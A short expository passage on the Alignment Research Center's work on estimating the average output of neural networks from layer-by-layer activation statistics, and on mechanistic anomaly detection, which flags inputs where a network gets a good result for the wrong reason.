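So far the results concern simple networks. ARC has an algorithm that, averaged over random weights, estimates the average output of fully connected networks more efficiently than sampling. It calculates means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the activations layer by layer. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure. ARC had made substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer, but one of its researchers later said that it does not yet fully understand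 a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into useful advice. ARC plans to look for that structure during training, since it may be hidden in the finished weights.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the part of the agenda closest to spurious correlations. It would flag an input on which the network gets a good result for the wrong reason, so it could in principle catch a correct answer that was based on the background. According to the same account, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why networks achieve a low loss at all.
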